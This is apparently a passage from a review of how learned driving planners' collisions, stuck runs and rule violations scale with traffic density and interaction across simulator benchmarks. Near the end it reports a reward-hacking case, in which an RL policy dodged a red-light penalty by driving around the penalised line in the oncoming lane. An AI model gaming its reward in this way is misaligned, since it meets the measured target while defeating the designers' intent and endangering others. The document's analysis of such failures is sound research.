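The predictive controller without a learned part is a useful control because it was never trained, so a mismatch between training and test traffic cannot explain its collisions. It follows a hand-written rule that brakes the car to a stop when the predicted time to collision drops below a threshold. This rule is weaker than the hard limits that barrier-function controllers impose. The controller's collision rate still rose from 10.5% to 22.3% and then 36.4% as traffic grew denser, so much of the rise for the learned planners probably reflects harder scenes.

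Judging by collision ratios, the learned planners' safety seems to have fallen more than the plain controller's as traffic grew denser. In the lightest traffic, the hybrid had half as many collisions as the plain controller. In the heaviest, it had only 12% fewer, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The ratio is misleading if some crashes are unavoidable. The surrounding vehicles in this test do not try to avoid collisions, and Rahmani and colleagues say that in some cases no driver could have prevented one. If such cases become more common as traffic grows, the ratio between any two planners' collision rates will move closer to 1, even if neither planner loses any skill. The absolute difference between the two planners barely changed, which is weak evidence of a loss of competence. For every 100 runs, the hybrid had 5.3 fewer collisions than the plain controller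 in light traffic, 5.1 fewer in moderate traffic and 4.2 fewer in heavy traffic.

The evidence against PPO alone is stronger. It had 4.6 fewer collisions per 100 runs than the plain controller in light traffic but 5.7 more in heavy traffic, and unavoidable crashes can't explain that reversal. In light traffic, 10.7% of its runs ended off the road or out of time, which gave it fewer chances to collide. But leaving those runs out raises its collision rate only from 5.9% to 6.6%, still well below the controller's 10.5%. PPO alone therefore seems to have coped worse as the junction filled up.

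The same planners then had to merge onto a motorway with 1, 2 or 4 other vehicles, without retraining. The hybrid and the plain controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs with one vehicle, and none with two. With four, the hybrid collided in 16.7% of runs and the plain controller in 12.2%. Exposure to more vehicles can't explain this increase by itself. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of at most about 0.3%, and if collisions rose in proportion to traffic, doubling the number of vehicles would raise that to only 0.6%.

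But the plain controller's rate jumped as well, so the cause can't be a failure of learning. The likeliest explanation is that four vehicles sometimes left no gap big enough to merge into. Risk on a road like this can stay near zero until the gaps run out and then rise steeply, a pattern that a single exponent $b$ would hide. (PPO alone drove off the road in every merging run, before traffic could make any difference.)

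### Heavy traffic or unfamiliar traffic?

The test with 40 cars in the CARLA town doubles the traffic and also puts the policy in scenes more crowded than any in its training, so either change could explain a rise in collisions. The empty town was also outside the training range, but ChatScene-PPO had its best result there, completing 90% of its runs.

The hybrid planner's results are easier to interpret because Rahmani and colleagues trained it only in the heaviest traffic. Its collision rate at that level was 32.2%, and its lowest rate at the junction came in light traffic, which was not part of its training. For this planner at least, dense traffic was dangerous even when it matched the training conditions. How policies cope with more vehicles than they trained with is a separate question, and of these three experiments, only the one in the CARLA town definitely tested it.

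### Traffic jams instead of crashes

A policy can also respond to heavy traffic by getting stuck. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained groups of cars to cooperate while merging from a slip road. Their method estimates how much each car contributes to the shared risk and applies the strongest corrections to those that contribute most. The scenes held 4–6, 6–8 or 8–10 vehicles. Policies controlled half of the vehicles, and the rest followed the Intelligent Driver Model with small random errors. The researchers ran 300 tests at each density.

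| Traffic | Every ramp car merged, no crash | Any crash in the scene | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 50.7% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| High | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |

The success rate fell by 57 percentage points, while the crash rate rose by less than 3. In nearly all of the additional failed runs, nobody crashed but at least one car failed to merge.

The definition of success explains a small part of this drop. A run succeeds only if *every* car that started on the ramp merges, and denser scenes have more such cars. If each car had the same independent chance of merging at all densities, going from two or three ramp cars to four or five would lower success from 88% to about 79%. The measured rate was only 31%, so each car's own chance of merging must have dropped, perhaps because one blocked car holds up those behind it.

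The crash figures cover all vehicles in a scene, so they should be compared with the number of vehicle pairs that could collide. Increasing traffic from about five vehicles to nine gives 3.6 times as many pairs, while crashes rose 2.3-fold, from 6 in 300 runs to 14. Crashes rose less than the increase in pairs would suggest, though the counts are small.

The share of moments in which the time to collision fell below a safety threshold, a measure of near misses, rose about fivefold, from 0.48% to 2.37%. This measure uses every decision step of every run, while the crash rate is based on only a couple of dozen crashes, so the cars' safety margins probably shrank more than the crash rate suggests.

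Teng and colleagues also tested other training methods on the same scenes, and these failed in very different ways. With MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, success fell from 78.7% to 12.3% as traffic grew denser, but the crash rate stayed about level, at 10.7%, 13.3% and 11.0%. With MAACKTR, the crash rate rose from 30.7% to 73.0%. The two methods had similar success rates in heavy traffic, 12.3% and 11.3%, but MAPPO's failures were mostly stuck cars, while MAACKTR's were mostly crashes.

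Teng and colleagues probably trained a new policy for each density, since they show a separate learning curve for each. If so, the heavy traffic was within the training range, and the table shows how well the method can do at each density after training at that density. It doesn't show how a single policy would perform as traffic grew denser.

### A network of 14 junctions

All the scenes so far are small. In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) simulated a network of 14 junctions with either 5,911 or 7,897 vehicles, of which 20 to 80% were robot vehicles. Within 30 metres of a junction without traffic lights, a robot vehicle used a learned policy to choose between going and stopping. Everywhere else it followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which the simulated human drivers followed at all times. The collision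 rate is the share of all vehicles, robot and human-driven, that collided at least once. It does not include cars left waiting at a junction, so a policy that stopped too often would look safe.

Fan varied how many junctions had lights and how many of the vehicles were robots, and ran each of the 20 combinations 100 times at both traffic volumes. With lights at only 2 junctions and 20% robot vehicles, the collision rate was 1.06% at the lower volume and 1.58% at the higher one. Collisions per vehicle rose by 49% while traffic rose by 34%, which gives a $b$ of about 1.4. Taken alone, that would suggest driving got somewhat worse. The same calculation for every combination gives these values of $b$:

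| Robot vehicles | 12 junctions without lights | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 40% | −0.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 6.9 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 4.6 | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Seven of the 20 values of $b$ are negative, meaning that vehicles collided less often in heavier traffic, while one is close to 7. No plausible effect of density would vary this much between neighbouring settings. The two traffic volumes are so close together that a 20% difference between two collision rates changes $b$ by about 0.6.

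Fan gives no error bars, but chance in the test runs is unlikely to be the main source of the scatter, because even the lowest rate in the study, 0.118%, corresponds to about 700 collided vehicles over 100 runs. The training is a more likely source. Fan trained a new policy for every setting, so each value in the table compares two different policies, and one may have turned out better by chance. Several training runs per setting would have shown how much of the scatter this explains.

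Averaging across all 20 combinations removes some of the noise. The mean collision rate was 1.13% at the lower volume and 1.51% at the higher one, which gives a $b$ of 0.99. That is almost exactly the value expected from exposure, but the close match is partly luck. Treating the 20 values as independent estimates gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.0, which includes both an improvement in safety per encounter and a serious decline.

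The share of robot vehicles had a larger and more regular effect than traffic volume. At the higher volume, the mean collision rate across the five layouts fell from 2.2% with 20% robot vehicles to 1.9%, 1.2% and then 0.8% as their share rose to 80%. Quadrupling the share of robot vehicles cut the collision rate per vehicle by nearly two-thirds, while cutting traffic volume by a quarter lowered it by only about a quarter.

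### More controlled cars in the same traffic

One result appears to show no effect of scale. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a roadside computer that steered one, two or three cars through a CARLA junction without traffic lights. The system failed in 0.01% of runs with one car, 0.03% with two and 0.02% with three. Autoware, a conventional open-source driving system, failed in 5.31% of runs when it controlled one car there, so the junction was not trivially easy. Yu and colleagues describe their system as robust to varying numbers of controlled vehicles.

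The traffic never got denser, though. The junction always had five vehicles, and so ten pairs that could collide, because each additional controlled car replaced one driven by CARLA's own traffic program. The failure rates are also too low to compare. They amount to about one, three and two failures in 10,000 test runs, and Yu and colleagues do not separate collisions from timeouts.

Using three controlled cars tests whether learned drivers get in one another's way, and at this size there is no sign that they do. But the test is mild, because one computer with a view of the whole junction controls all three, and it gives little idea of what would happen with more vehicles. If the 0.02% failure rate consisted entirely of collisions spread evenly over the ten pairs of vehicles, a junction of the same size with 20 vehicles would have 190 pairs and a failure rate of about 0.38%. A test that always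 has five vehicles could not detect this 19-fold increase, which would occur even if none of the drivers got worse.

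## Does the amount of interaction matter more than the number of vehicles?

The amount of interaction probably matters more than the number of vehicles, but no published experiment seems to have separated the two. Scenes with more interaction usually contain more vehicles, and the test sets that researchers compare also differ in other ways. Planners' scores fall steeply in interactive scenes, mostly because the cars don't finish their trips. Collisions also rise for some planners, but they explain only a small part of the drop in scores.

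### Counting crossed paths

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure interaction in *Nocturne*, a simulator built on short Waymo recordings without traffic lights. They drew each human driver's path as a line and counted how often it crossed the lines of other vehicles. About a quarter of vehicles had at least one crossing. A learned policy then drove up to 20 vehicles per scene, and about a fifth of its vehicles hit another vehicle or the edge of the road. As the number of crossings in a vehicle's recorded path increased, the policy's crash rate rose steeply and the rate at which it reached its goal fell steeply.

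The measure has limitations, some of which the researchers point out. Two oncoming cars that both turn left may have to coordinate even though their paths never cross, so the measure can miss their interaction. It can also count a crossing when one car follows another, because their paths nearly coincide. And it ignores timing, so two cars that use the same spot several seconds apart can count as an interaction.

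Even with a perfect count, more collisions would not prove that the policy handles interaction badly, because each crossing is another chance to collide. If 10% of vehicles with one crossing collide, then by the pair-counting argument 27% of vehicles with three would collide, even if the policy handled each crossing equally well. Vehicles with many crossings were probably also in busier scenes, since Vinitsky and colleagues did not hold the number of vehicles fixed. In their simulator, other vehicles also block the policy's view, so more is hidden in a busy scene.

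The data also contain errors. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' movements, 4.9% of vehicles were counted as colliding, although the Waymo recordings contain almost no real collisions. About 3% of recorded paths crossed a road edge that the map wrongly showed as impassable, and about 2% of vehicles overlapped something at the start, mostly in car parks, which together could explain nearly all of the 4.9%. The researchers removed such vehicles from the policy's control, but these faults are unlikely to be spread evenly across scenes. A full car park has many vehicles close together but may have few crossing paths, so errors there would exaggerate the danger of having more vehicles.

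### A broader score for interaction

BehaviorBench, the 2026 test suite from Distelzweig and colleagues, uses path crossings as one of six ingredients in an interactivity score:

$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right).$$

Each $c_i$ is a measurement from the recorded scene, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the level at which it receives the maximum score. The multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 otherwise.

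| Measurement | Weight | Full marks at |
|---|---|---|
| Agents whose paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time with a collision less than 3 seconds away | 0.20 | 6 seconds |
| Changes in acceleration near other agents | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering near other agents | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Agents within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 metres |

The number of vehicles has little influence on this score. For example, a scene on a straight road with 30 other cars within 40 metres of the ego vehicle and a goal 100 metres ahead scores 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.10, if no paths cross and nobody comes close to a collision. A left turn with only four other cars nearby and a goal 50 metres away scores 0.49 if all four cross the ego vehicle's path and three seconds are spent close to a collision, even before any points for braking or steering.

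Distelzweig and colleagues compared the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes from the Waymo validation data (Interactive1k) with another 1,000 drawn at random (Random1k). The comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because Interactive1k consists mostly of dense urban scenes. It also favours scenes that require a turn or a lane change, and scenes with distant goals, which give the car more opportunity to crash and less chance of arriving in time.

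That last preference matters for PDM, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. PDM generates 15 candidate trajectories along its lane, assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, and picks the candidate with the best balance of safety, progress and comfort. It cannot change lanes, so it cannot complete some of the scenes in Interactive1k.

### Unfinished trips and extra collisions

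The table compares results on Random1k and Interactive1k when the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Each cell gives the Random1k figure first. PPO here is a policy trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. SMART, which the researchers also tested as a planner, is a model trained to imitate human traffic.

| Planner | Overall score | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
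|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 63.91 → 24.11 | 1.2% → 1.7% | 67.7% → 24.8% |
| PPO | 58.11 → 45.08 | 1.4% → 4.0% | 92.2% → 80.2% |
| SMART | 48.13 → 28.13 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 58.1% → 34.0% |
| PDM and PPO combined | 69.08 → 57.10 | 0.7% → 0.8% | 92.5% → 76.7% |

(The overall scores of the two planners that use PPO are averages over three training runs. Their other figures seem to come from a single run, in which PPO scored 59.86 and 47.79.)

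PDM's overall score fell far more than PPO's from random to interactive scenes, but PPO's collisions rose more. PDM caused 12 collisions in 1,000 random scenes and 17 in 1,000 interactive ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. PPO's collisions rose from 14 to 40, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The scoring rule explains the mismatch. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so a car that waits too long at a junction scores the same as one that crashes there. PDM's score fell by about 40 points, of which its five extra collisions account for at most half a point. In the PPO run with detailed figures, the extra collisions account for less than 2 of the 12 points lost. Most of the rest comes from unfinished trips and poorer alignment with the lane.

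PDM's low collision rate can also mislead, because a car that stays still is unlikely to hit anything. In 73% of the interactive scenes, PDM did not arrive, cause a collision or leave the road. Its collisions per 100 completed trips rose from 1.8 to 6.9, compared with a rise from 1.5 to 5.0 for PPO. This measure overstates PDM's risk, since unfinished runs also involve some driving, but it suggests that much of PDM's safety came from not moving.

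The combined planner uses PDM unless all 15 candidates score zero. When they do, it simulates the eight actions that PPO rates most likely, for one second each, and chooses the best. In interactive scenes, it reached the goal three times as often as PDM and caused half as many collisions.

But that result depends on the kind of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues also ran the tests with six other kinds of traffic that react to the ego vehicle. On average across the seven kinds, all three planners had more at-fault collisions in the more interactive scenes. The combined planner's collision rate rose from 0.9% to 2.0%, PDM's from 2.0% to 3.4% and PPO's from 1.6% to 4.0%, even though PPO's rate among copies of itself never exceeded 0.5%. The true increase may be larger, because the at-fault count leaves out many side impacts, which are most likely at junctions.

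It is unclear whether PPO drove worse per encounter. Its collisions in Intelligent Driver Model traffic rose 2.9-fold from random to interactive scenes, but exposure would explain the entire rise if an interactive scene contains about three times as many encounters as a random one. That ratio is plausible because the interactive set was chosen largely for its crossing paths, but the paper does not give the average number of crossings in either set.

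### From Val14 to interPlan

A similar gap between score and safety appears in the nuPlan tests. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan because the planner PDM had nearly solved the Val14 benchmark without being able to change lanes. They searched Val14 for lane changes that required interaction and found none. interPlan therefore adds obstacles, pedestrians and traffic to real scenes, or moves the goal into another lane.

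Distelzweig and colleagues report every part of the score for both sets:

| Measure, out of 100 | PDM, Val14 | PDM, interPlan | PPO, Val14 | PPO, interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 92.13 | 41.68 | 67.24 | 42.10 |
| No at-fault collision | 97.90 | 91.25 | 91.46 | 90.00 |
| Time to collision | 93.83 | 90.00 | 62.52 | 65.00 |
| Made minimum progress | 99.11 | 81.25 | 99.11 | 81.25 |
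| Progress along the route | 90.26 | 44.91 | 92.26 | 69.62 |
| Comfort | 94.72 | 93.75 | 39.18 | 11.25 |
| Stayed on the drivable area | 99.46 | 100 | 99.19 | 93.75 |
| Driving direction | 99.96 | 100 | 92.13 | 61.25 |
| Speed limit | 99.83 | 100 | 93.76 | 94.55 |

PDM's overall score fell by 50 points. A collision can at most reduce a run's score to zero, so the 6.65-point drop in the collision measure accounts for at most about 7 of those points. Most of the loss came from failure to make progress. interPlan magnifies this loss by giving a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle zero for the whole scene.

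*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BIBeR, a newer planner that repeatedly revises its forecast of how the ego vehicle and the cars around it will respond to one another. One version scored 60.05 on interPlan, 18 points more than PDM, but its collision measure was 91.25, the same as PDM's, so the entire improvement came from something other than fewer collisions.

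Still, PDM's collision rate, inferred from its collision measure, rose about fourfold, from 2.1% on Val14 to 8.75% on interPlan. The true increase may be steeper, because some of the Val14 collisions were not real driving errors. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM scored below 60 and traced 20 of the low scores to faults in the simulation, such as a car that started off the road. Another eight scenes involved unrealistically unsafe behaviour by the surrounding traffic.

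Dense traffic was probably not the cause of the increase. In Hallgarten and colleagues' own tests, PDM had no collisions in the 30 scenes that required a lane change, including the ten with the heaviest traffic, though it never reached the goal lane. If it behaved the same way for Distelzweig and colleagues, all its collisions happened in the other 50 scenes, which feature jaywalkers, construction zones, crashed cars and parked vehicles. Jaywalkers are the most likely cause, since PDM's average score in the scenes with them was only 48. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus is a demanding interaction even when traffic is light.

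PPO already caused collisions in about 8.5% of ordinary Val14 scenes, so it is not a sign of robustness that its collision measure hardly changed on interPlan. It also lost points there in ways that PDM did not, especially for driving against the direction of traffic.

interPlan has only 80 scenes, too few to measure the size of either change precisely. PDM's collision rate is equivalent to seven collisions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 17%. PPO's is equivalent to eight, which is compatible with about 5% to 19%. PPO's true rate on interPlan could therefore be more than a third below its Val14 rate or more than double it.

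### Three levels of traffic, ten scenes each

interPlan does vary traffic density while keeping the task the same. In its lane-change scenes, the largest distance between neighbouring cars in a lane is 100 metres in light traffic, 50 in medium and 33 in heavy. Hallgarten and colleagues also varied the drivers. Some brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive ones react only once it has fully merged.

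Below are the overall scores from their tests, except for FlowDrive*, a learned planner with hand-written post-processing, which Le Large and colleagues tested.

| Planner | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Intelligent Driver Model with lane changes | 71 | 21 | 70 |
| DTPP (learned) | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 18 | 16 | 44 |
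| FlowDrive* (learned, with rules) | 68 | 41 | 39 |

FlowDrive* lost 29 points as traffic grew denser, which seems to fit the expected pattern, but GC-PGP scored highest in the heaviest traffic. The rule-based planner that can change lanes scored 50 points lower in medium traffic than in lighter or heavier traffic. Each level has only ten scenes, so five runs that drop to zero can lower the average by that much. PDM's scores are flat because it stays in its lane regardless of traffic.

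The ability to change lanes had a bigger and clearer effect. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues tested SPDM, a version of PDM that can change lanes but still assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity. Across the 30 lane-change scenes, it had no at-fault collisions and scored 84.07, compared with 61.55 for PDM. In this traffic, a planner could handle the interactive scenes without predicting how others would react.

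### The same vehicles, driving differently

Traffic built on the Intelligent Driver Model may make these merges too easy. Replacing it with learned traffic changes how the other vehicles interact with the ego vehicle without adding more vehicles, so it comes closer to testing the effect of interaction alone.

SPDM's score in the 30 lane-change scenes dropped from 84.07 to 63.40 when Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues made this replacement. SPDM and the two versions of BIBeR had no at-fault collisions in the original traffic and one to three each in the learned traffic, but those counts are too small to prove an increase. Near misses give stronger evidence of a change. SPDM kept a safe time to collision in 29 of 30 scenes before the replacement and 20 afterwards, while the standard version of BIBeR went from 30 to 26. Anticipating other drivers' reactions seems to have helped once those reactions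 became more realistic.

In nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues made the same kind of replacement on a larger set of scenes, called Test14-hard. PDM's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33. Two planners trained by imitation improved, PlanTF from 60.34 to 73.41 and Diffusion-Planner from 68.83 to 75.70. Both had scored below PDM in the old traffic but scored above it in the new traffic. One likely reason is that these planners learned from human traffic, which the learned agents resemble more closely than the old agents did. The effect of interaction therefore depends on the kind of behaviour as well as the amount, and it differs between planners.

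Peng and colleagues also compared Test14-hard with Test14-random, a sample of more ordinary scenes. In the table, a failed run is one that scored zero, which can happen without a collision. All figures are for learned traffic.

| Driver | Score, random → hard | Failed runs, random → hard |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | 94.25 → 85.85 | 2.7% → 8.5% |
| PDM | 90.62 → 67.33 | 4.6% → 19.1% |
| PlanTF | 84.98 → 73.41 | 10.4% → 20.6% |
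| Diffusion-Planner | 88.46 → 75.70 | 6.4% → 15.8% |

PDM's large drop is partly a result of how the test scenes were chosen. For each scene type, Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes out of 100 on which PDM performed worst. The replayed human drives are a better reference. Their failures tripled, although the people in the recordings presumably drove without crashing. Some of the extra failures must therefore come from the test itself, for example from recording errors or simulated cars that move into the path of the replayed vehicle, which can't respond. Failures roughly doubled for PlanTF and rose 2.5-fold for Diffusion-Planner, both smaller increases than for the replayed drives.

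Peng and colleagues do not report collisions for each planner, but Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues do for theirs, using the same two sets of scenes and a different learned traffic model. SPDM was in no more danger on the hard scenes than on the random ones, with collision measures of 97.79 and 97.14. It was slower on the hard scenes, where its progress along the route fell to 71.93, from 89.51 on the random ones.

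### Changing one factor at a time

Comparisons between whole test sets always mix several causes. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) avoid this by changing one measured feature of a CARLA scene in small steps. For each step, they estimate how often a planner attempts a manoeuvre and how often it completes the manoeuvre without contact.

In two of the seven series, the ego vehicle must turn left at a traffic light across a single lane of oncoming cars. One series changes the cars' speed and keeps their spacing fixed, while the other changes the spacing and keeps the speed fixed. Ignoring the length of the cars, a spacing of 40 metres at 10 metres per second leaves a gap of four seconds. So does a spacing of 20 metres at 5 metres per second, with twice as many cars on the same stretch of road. Raising the speed at a fixed spacing shortens the gap, so the speed series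 makes the interaction harder without making the traffic denser.

The learned planners rarely waited for a usable gap, even those that reliably stopped when two parked cars blocked the road. In the blocked-road test, which had hardly any traffic and nobody to negotiate with, TFv6 and TF++ stopped in all 12 runs, while SimLingo and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. Waiting for moving traffic seems to be a separate skill from stopping for an obstacle, and a planner can lack either one however few vehicles are present.

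*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) offers another partial solution. Its test set runs each of ten base scenes with eight types of interaction, for 80 scenes in total. This allows comparisons between types of interaction in the same setting, but the test set does not vary the number of vehicles independently.

The experiment still needs a condition that adds vehicles without adding interaction. A full test could place either 5 or 20 vehicles at the same junction and, for each total, have either one or four of them cross the ego vehicle's path. The rest could be parked or drive on a separate carriageway within view. If collisions rose when only these non-crossing vehicles were added, the problem would lie in how the policy processes a crowded scene, perhaps because its list of nearest neighbours fills up with irrelevant cars. If collisions rose only when more vehicles crossed, researchers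 could divide the number of collisions by the number of encounters to see whether each encounter had become more dangerous.

Existing data could provide a rough answer sooner. Distelzweig and colleagues already had to count the crossing paths and the agents within 40 metres in every scene to calculate their interactivity score. Comparing collision rates between scenes that match on one count but differ on the other would require no new simulations.

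## Do traffic-rule violations rise along with collisions?

Collision rates and rule-violation rates often change independently. Learned policies run stop signs and red lights largely because the training reward omitted those rules or defined them differently from the test. Driving off the road is more clearly linked to traffic density, but only with some training rewards.

### Three sets of routes

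Sisask and colleagues tested their two Tartu policies on three sets of CARLA routes. One is a transformer, a network that relates every object in view to every other. The other, Deep Sets, is a simpler network that condenses each type of object into one summary. The table also includes Gigaflow, the larger self-play system whose method they tried to reproduce. Figures are per kilometre, the usual CARLA unit.

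| Policy | Routes | Vehicle collisions | Red lights | Stop signs | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Testing routes | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Transformer | LAV | 0.04 | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| Transformer | Longest6 | 0.10 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Deep Sets | Testing routes | 0.16 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 3.28 |
| Deep Sets | LAV | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.91 | 2.61 |
| Deep Sets | Longest6 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 3.99 |
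| Gigaflow | Testing routes | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Gigaflow | LAV | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gigaflow | Longest6 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The transformer's collision rate was five times as high on Longest6 as on the testing routes, but its red-light rate was only 28% higher and its stop-sign rate was slightly lower. It violated both rules most often on the LAV routes, where it had few collisions. Deep Sets had more than twice as many collisions per kilometre on Longest6 as on the testing routes, but 85% fewer red-light violations.

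These figures show that collisions and violations can vary separately, but they can't show the effect of density without the traffic density on each set of routes. The number of signs and lights also affects how many violations occur. A kilometre with four stop signs offers four times as many chances to run one as a kilometre with a single sign, so violations per sign would be a fairer measure. Deep Sets completed only 36% of the average Longest6 route and often got stuck, so it may have reached few traffic lights. The transformer had only 15 vehicle collisions across all three sets, so the fivefold difference is very rough. Two of those collisions happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

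### Stop signs at empty junctions

The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated every line as a yield sign and gave no penalty for crossing one. This training therefore encourages a policy to stop at these lines only if it might otherwise hit something.

Researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was at the junction or none required a response. In another 24%, the policy stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous because the policy drove through without stopping when it should have yielded.

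Heavier traffic could reduce the number of violations a policy commits while making its driving more dangerous. Suppose a policy ignores every stop sign at an empty junction. When another vehicle is coming, it stops correctly half the time, stops in the wrong place 30% of the time and dangerously drives through 20% of the time. If another vehicle is coming at 20 of 100 junctions, the policy commits 90 violations, 4 of them dangerous. If another vehicle is coming at 60, it commits 70 violations, 12 of them dangerous.

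One learned policy did not follow right-of-way rules even when only two vehicles met. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars avoided colliding because the same policy drove both, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way.

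The policy also often failed to yield to pedestrians. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15% of scenes and behind them in 71%. The policy had no reward for yielding to pedestrians, and the problem appeared even with only one pedestrian.

The policy did learn to follow some rules without a separate penalty for breaking them. In 128 scenes that required a lane change before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. A car turning from the wrong lane tends to cut across other vehicles, so the collision penalty may have been enough to discourage this.

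### A mismatch and a loophole at red lights

Training penalized red-light violations but not stop-sign violations. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the transformer and estimate that about 84% came from the mismatch in definitions described earlier. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction.

Traffic could still affect this count. A car that crosses the line on green and then stops behind a queue is more likely to still be just past the line when the light changes. The count could therefore rise with density even if the policy never drives past a red light.

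*TerraZero* (2026), another self-play simulator, counts a violation only if the vehicle's path crosses the stop bar while the light is red. Under that definition, most of the 84% would disappear. If 16% remained in each route set, the transformer's rates would fall to about 0.35, 0.59 and 0.45 per kilometre, still far above Gigaflow's.

In that remaining 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the red-light penalty, which is known as reward hacking. The penalized line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Training also penalized driving against the direction of the road, but by at most about 0.025 points per tenth of a second. Two seconds in the oncoming lane therefore brought a penalty of at most about 0.5 points, compared with 1 point for crossing the line on red at the settings used in the tests.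 Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

Gigaflow complicates this explanation. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way, yet its policy almost never ran a red light in CARLA. Either some detail of the training differed, or the policy learned to clear junctions in a way that avoided the mismatch.

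### Fewer collisions, more red lights

Other planners also committed very different violations on the same test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared four systems that drive from sensor data. On the Town05 Long routes, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre, the most of the four, while LMDrive and InterFuser ran none. Yet Transfuser ran at most 0.21 red lights per kilometre on any of four benchmarks, while LMDrive ran 2.89 per kilometre on one of them. Unlike in the Tartu cases, most of these red-light violations happened after the light had been red for a while.

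*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 76 CARLA leaderboard routes and on dense NoCrash traffic in two towns. The PlanRL planner combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a program that turns its decisions into a trajectory. Roach, an older policy, controls the steering and pedals directly. The researchers also tested each planner with a hand-written emergency brake. Each cell gives vehicle collisions per kilometre, then red-light violations per kilometre.

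| Planner | Leaderboard routes | Town01, dense | Town02, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanRL | 0.31 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.08 |
| PlanRL with brake | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| Roach | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.34 |
| Roach with brake | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.04 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.72 |

PlanRL's collision rate varied more than sixfold between settings, while its red-light rate barely changed. Roach's collision and red-light rates both rose about threefold from the leaderboard routes to Town02. Since both NoCrash towns had dense traffic, the gap between them must come largely from differences in their roads and routes.

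In all six comparisons, the emergency brake reduced the average collision rate and raised the average red-light rate, though some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The red-light rate may have risen because a car that brakes just past the stop line is still there when the light changes.

Changing the reward can also reduce violations without any change in traffic. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding a red-light reward cut the red-light violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six composite nuPlan scores. Those scores don't include red-light violations, so choosing the policy with the best scores would have favored the one that ran more red lights.

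### Pushed off the road

The CARLA junction experiment by Abouelazm and colleagues gives the best evidence that a traffic-rule violation becomes more common as traffic gets denser. Under their full reward, the share of runs that ended off the road rose from 7.3% to 12.8% as density doubled. Their simpler rewards did not produce this rise.

A car that crashes can't leave the road later in the same run, so the last column excludes runs that ended in a collision.

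| Reward | Left the road, density 0.5 → 1.0 | Left the road, among runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and rules only | 23.2% → 16.7% | 40% → 44% |
| Lane-keeping and comfort added | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Risk term added (full reward) | 7.3% → 12.8% | 9% → 21% |

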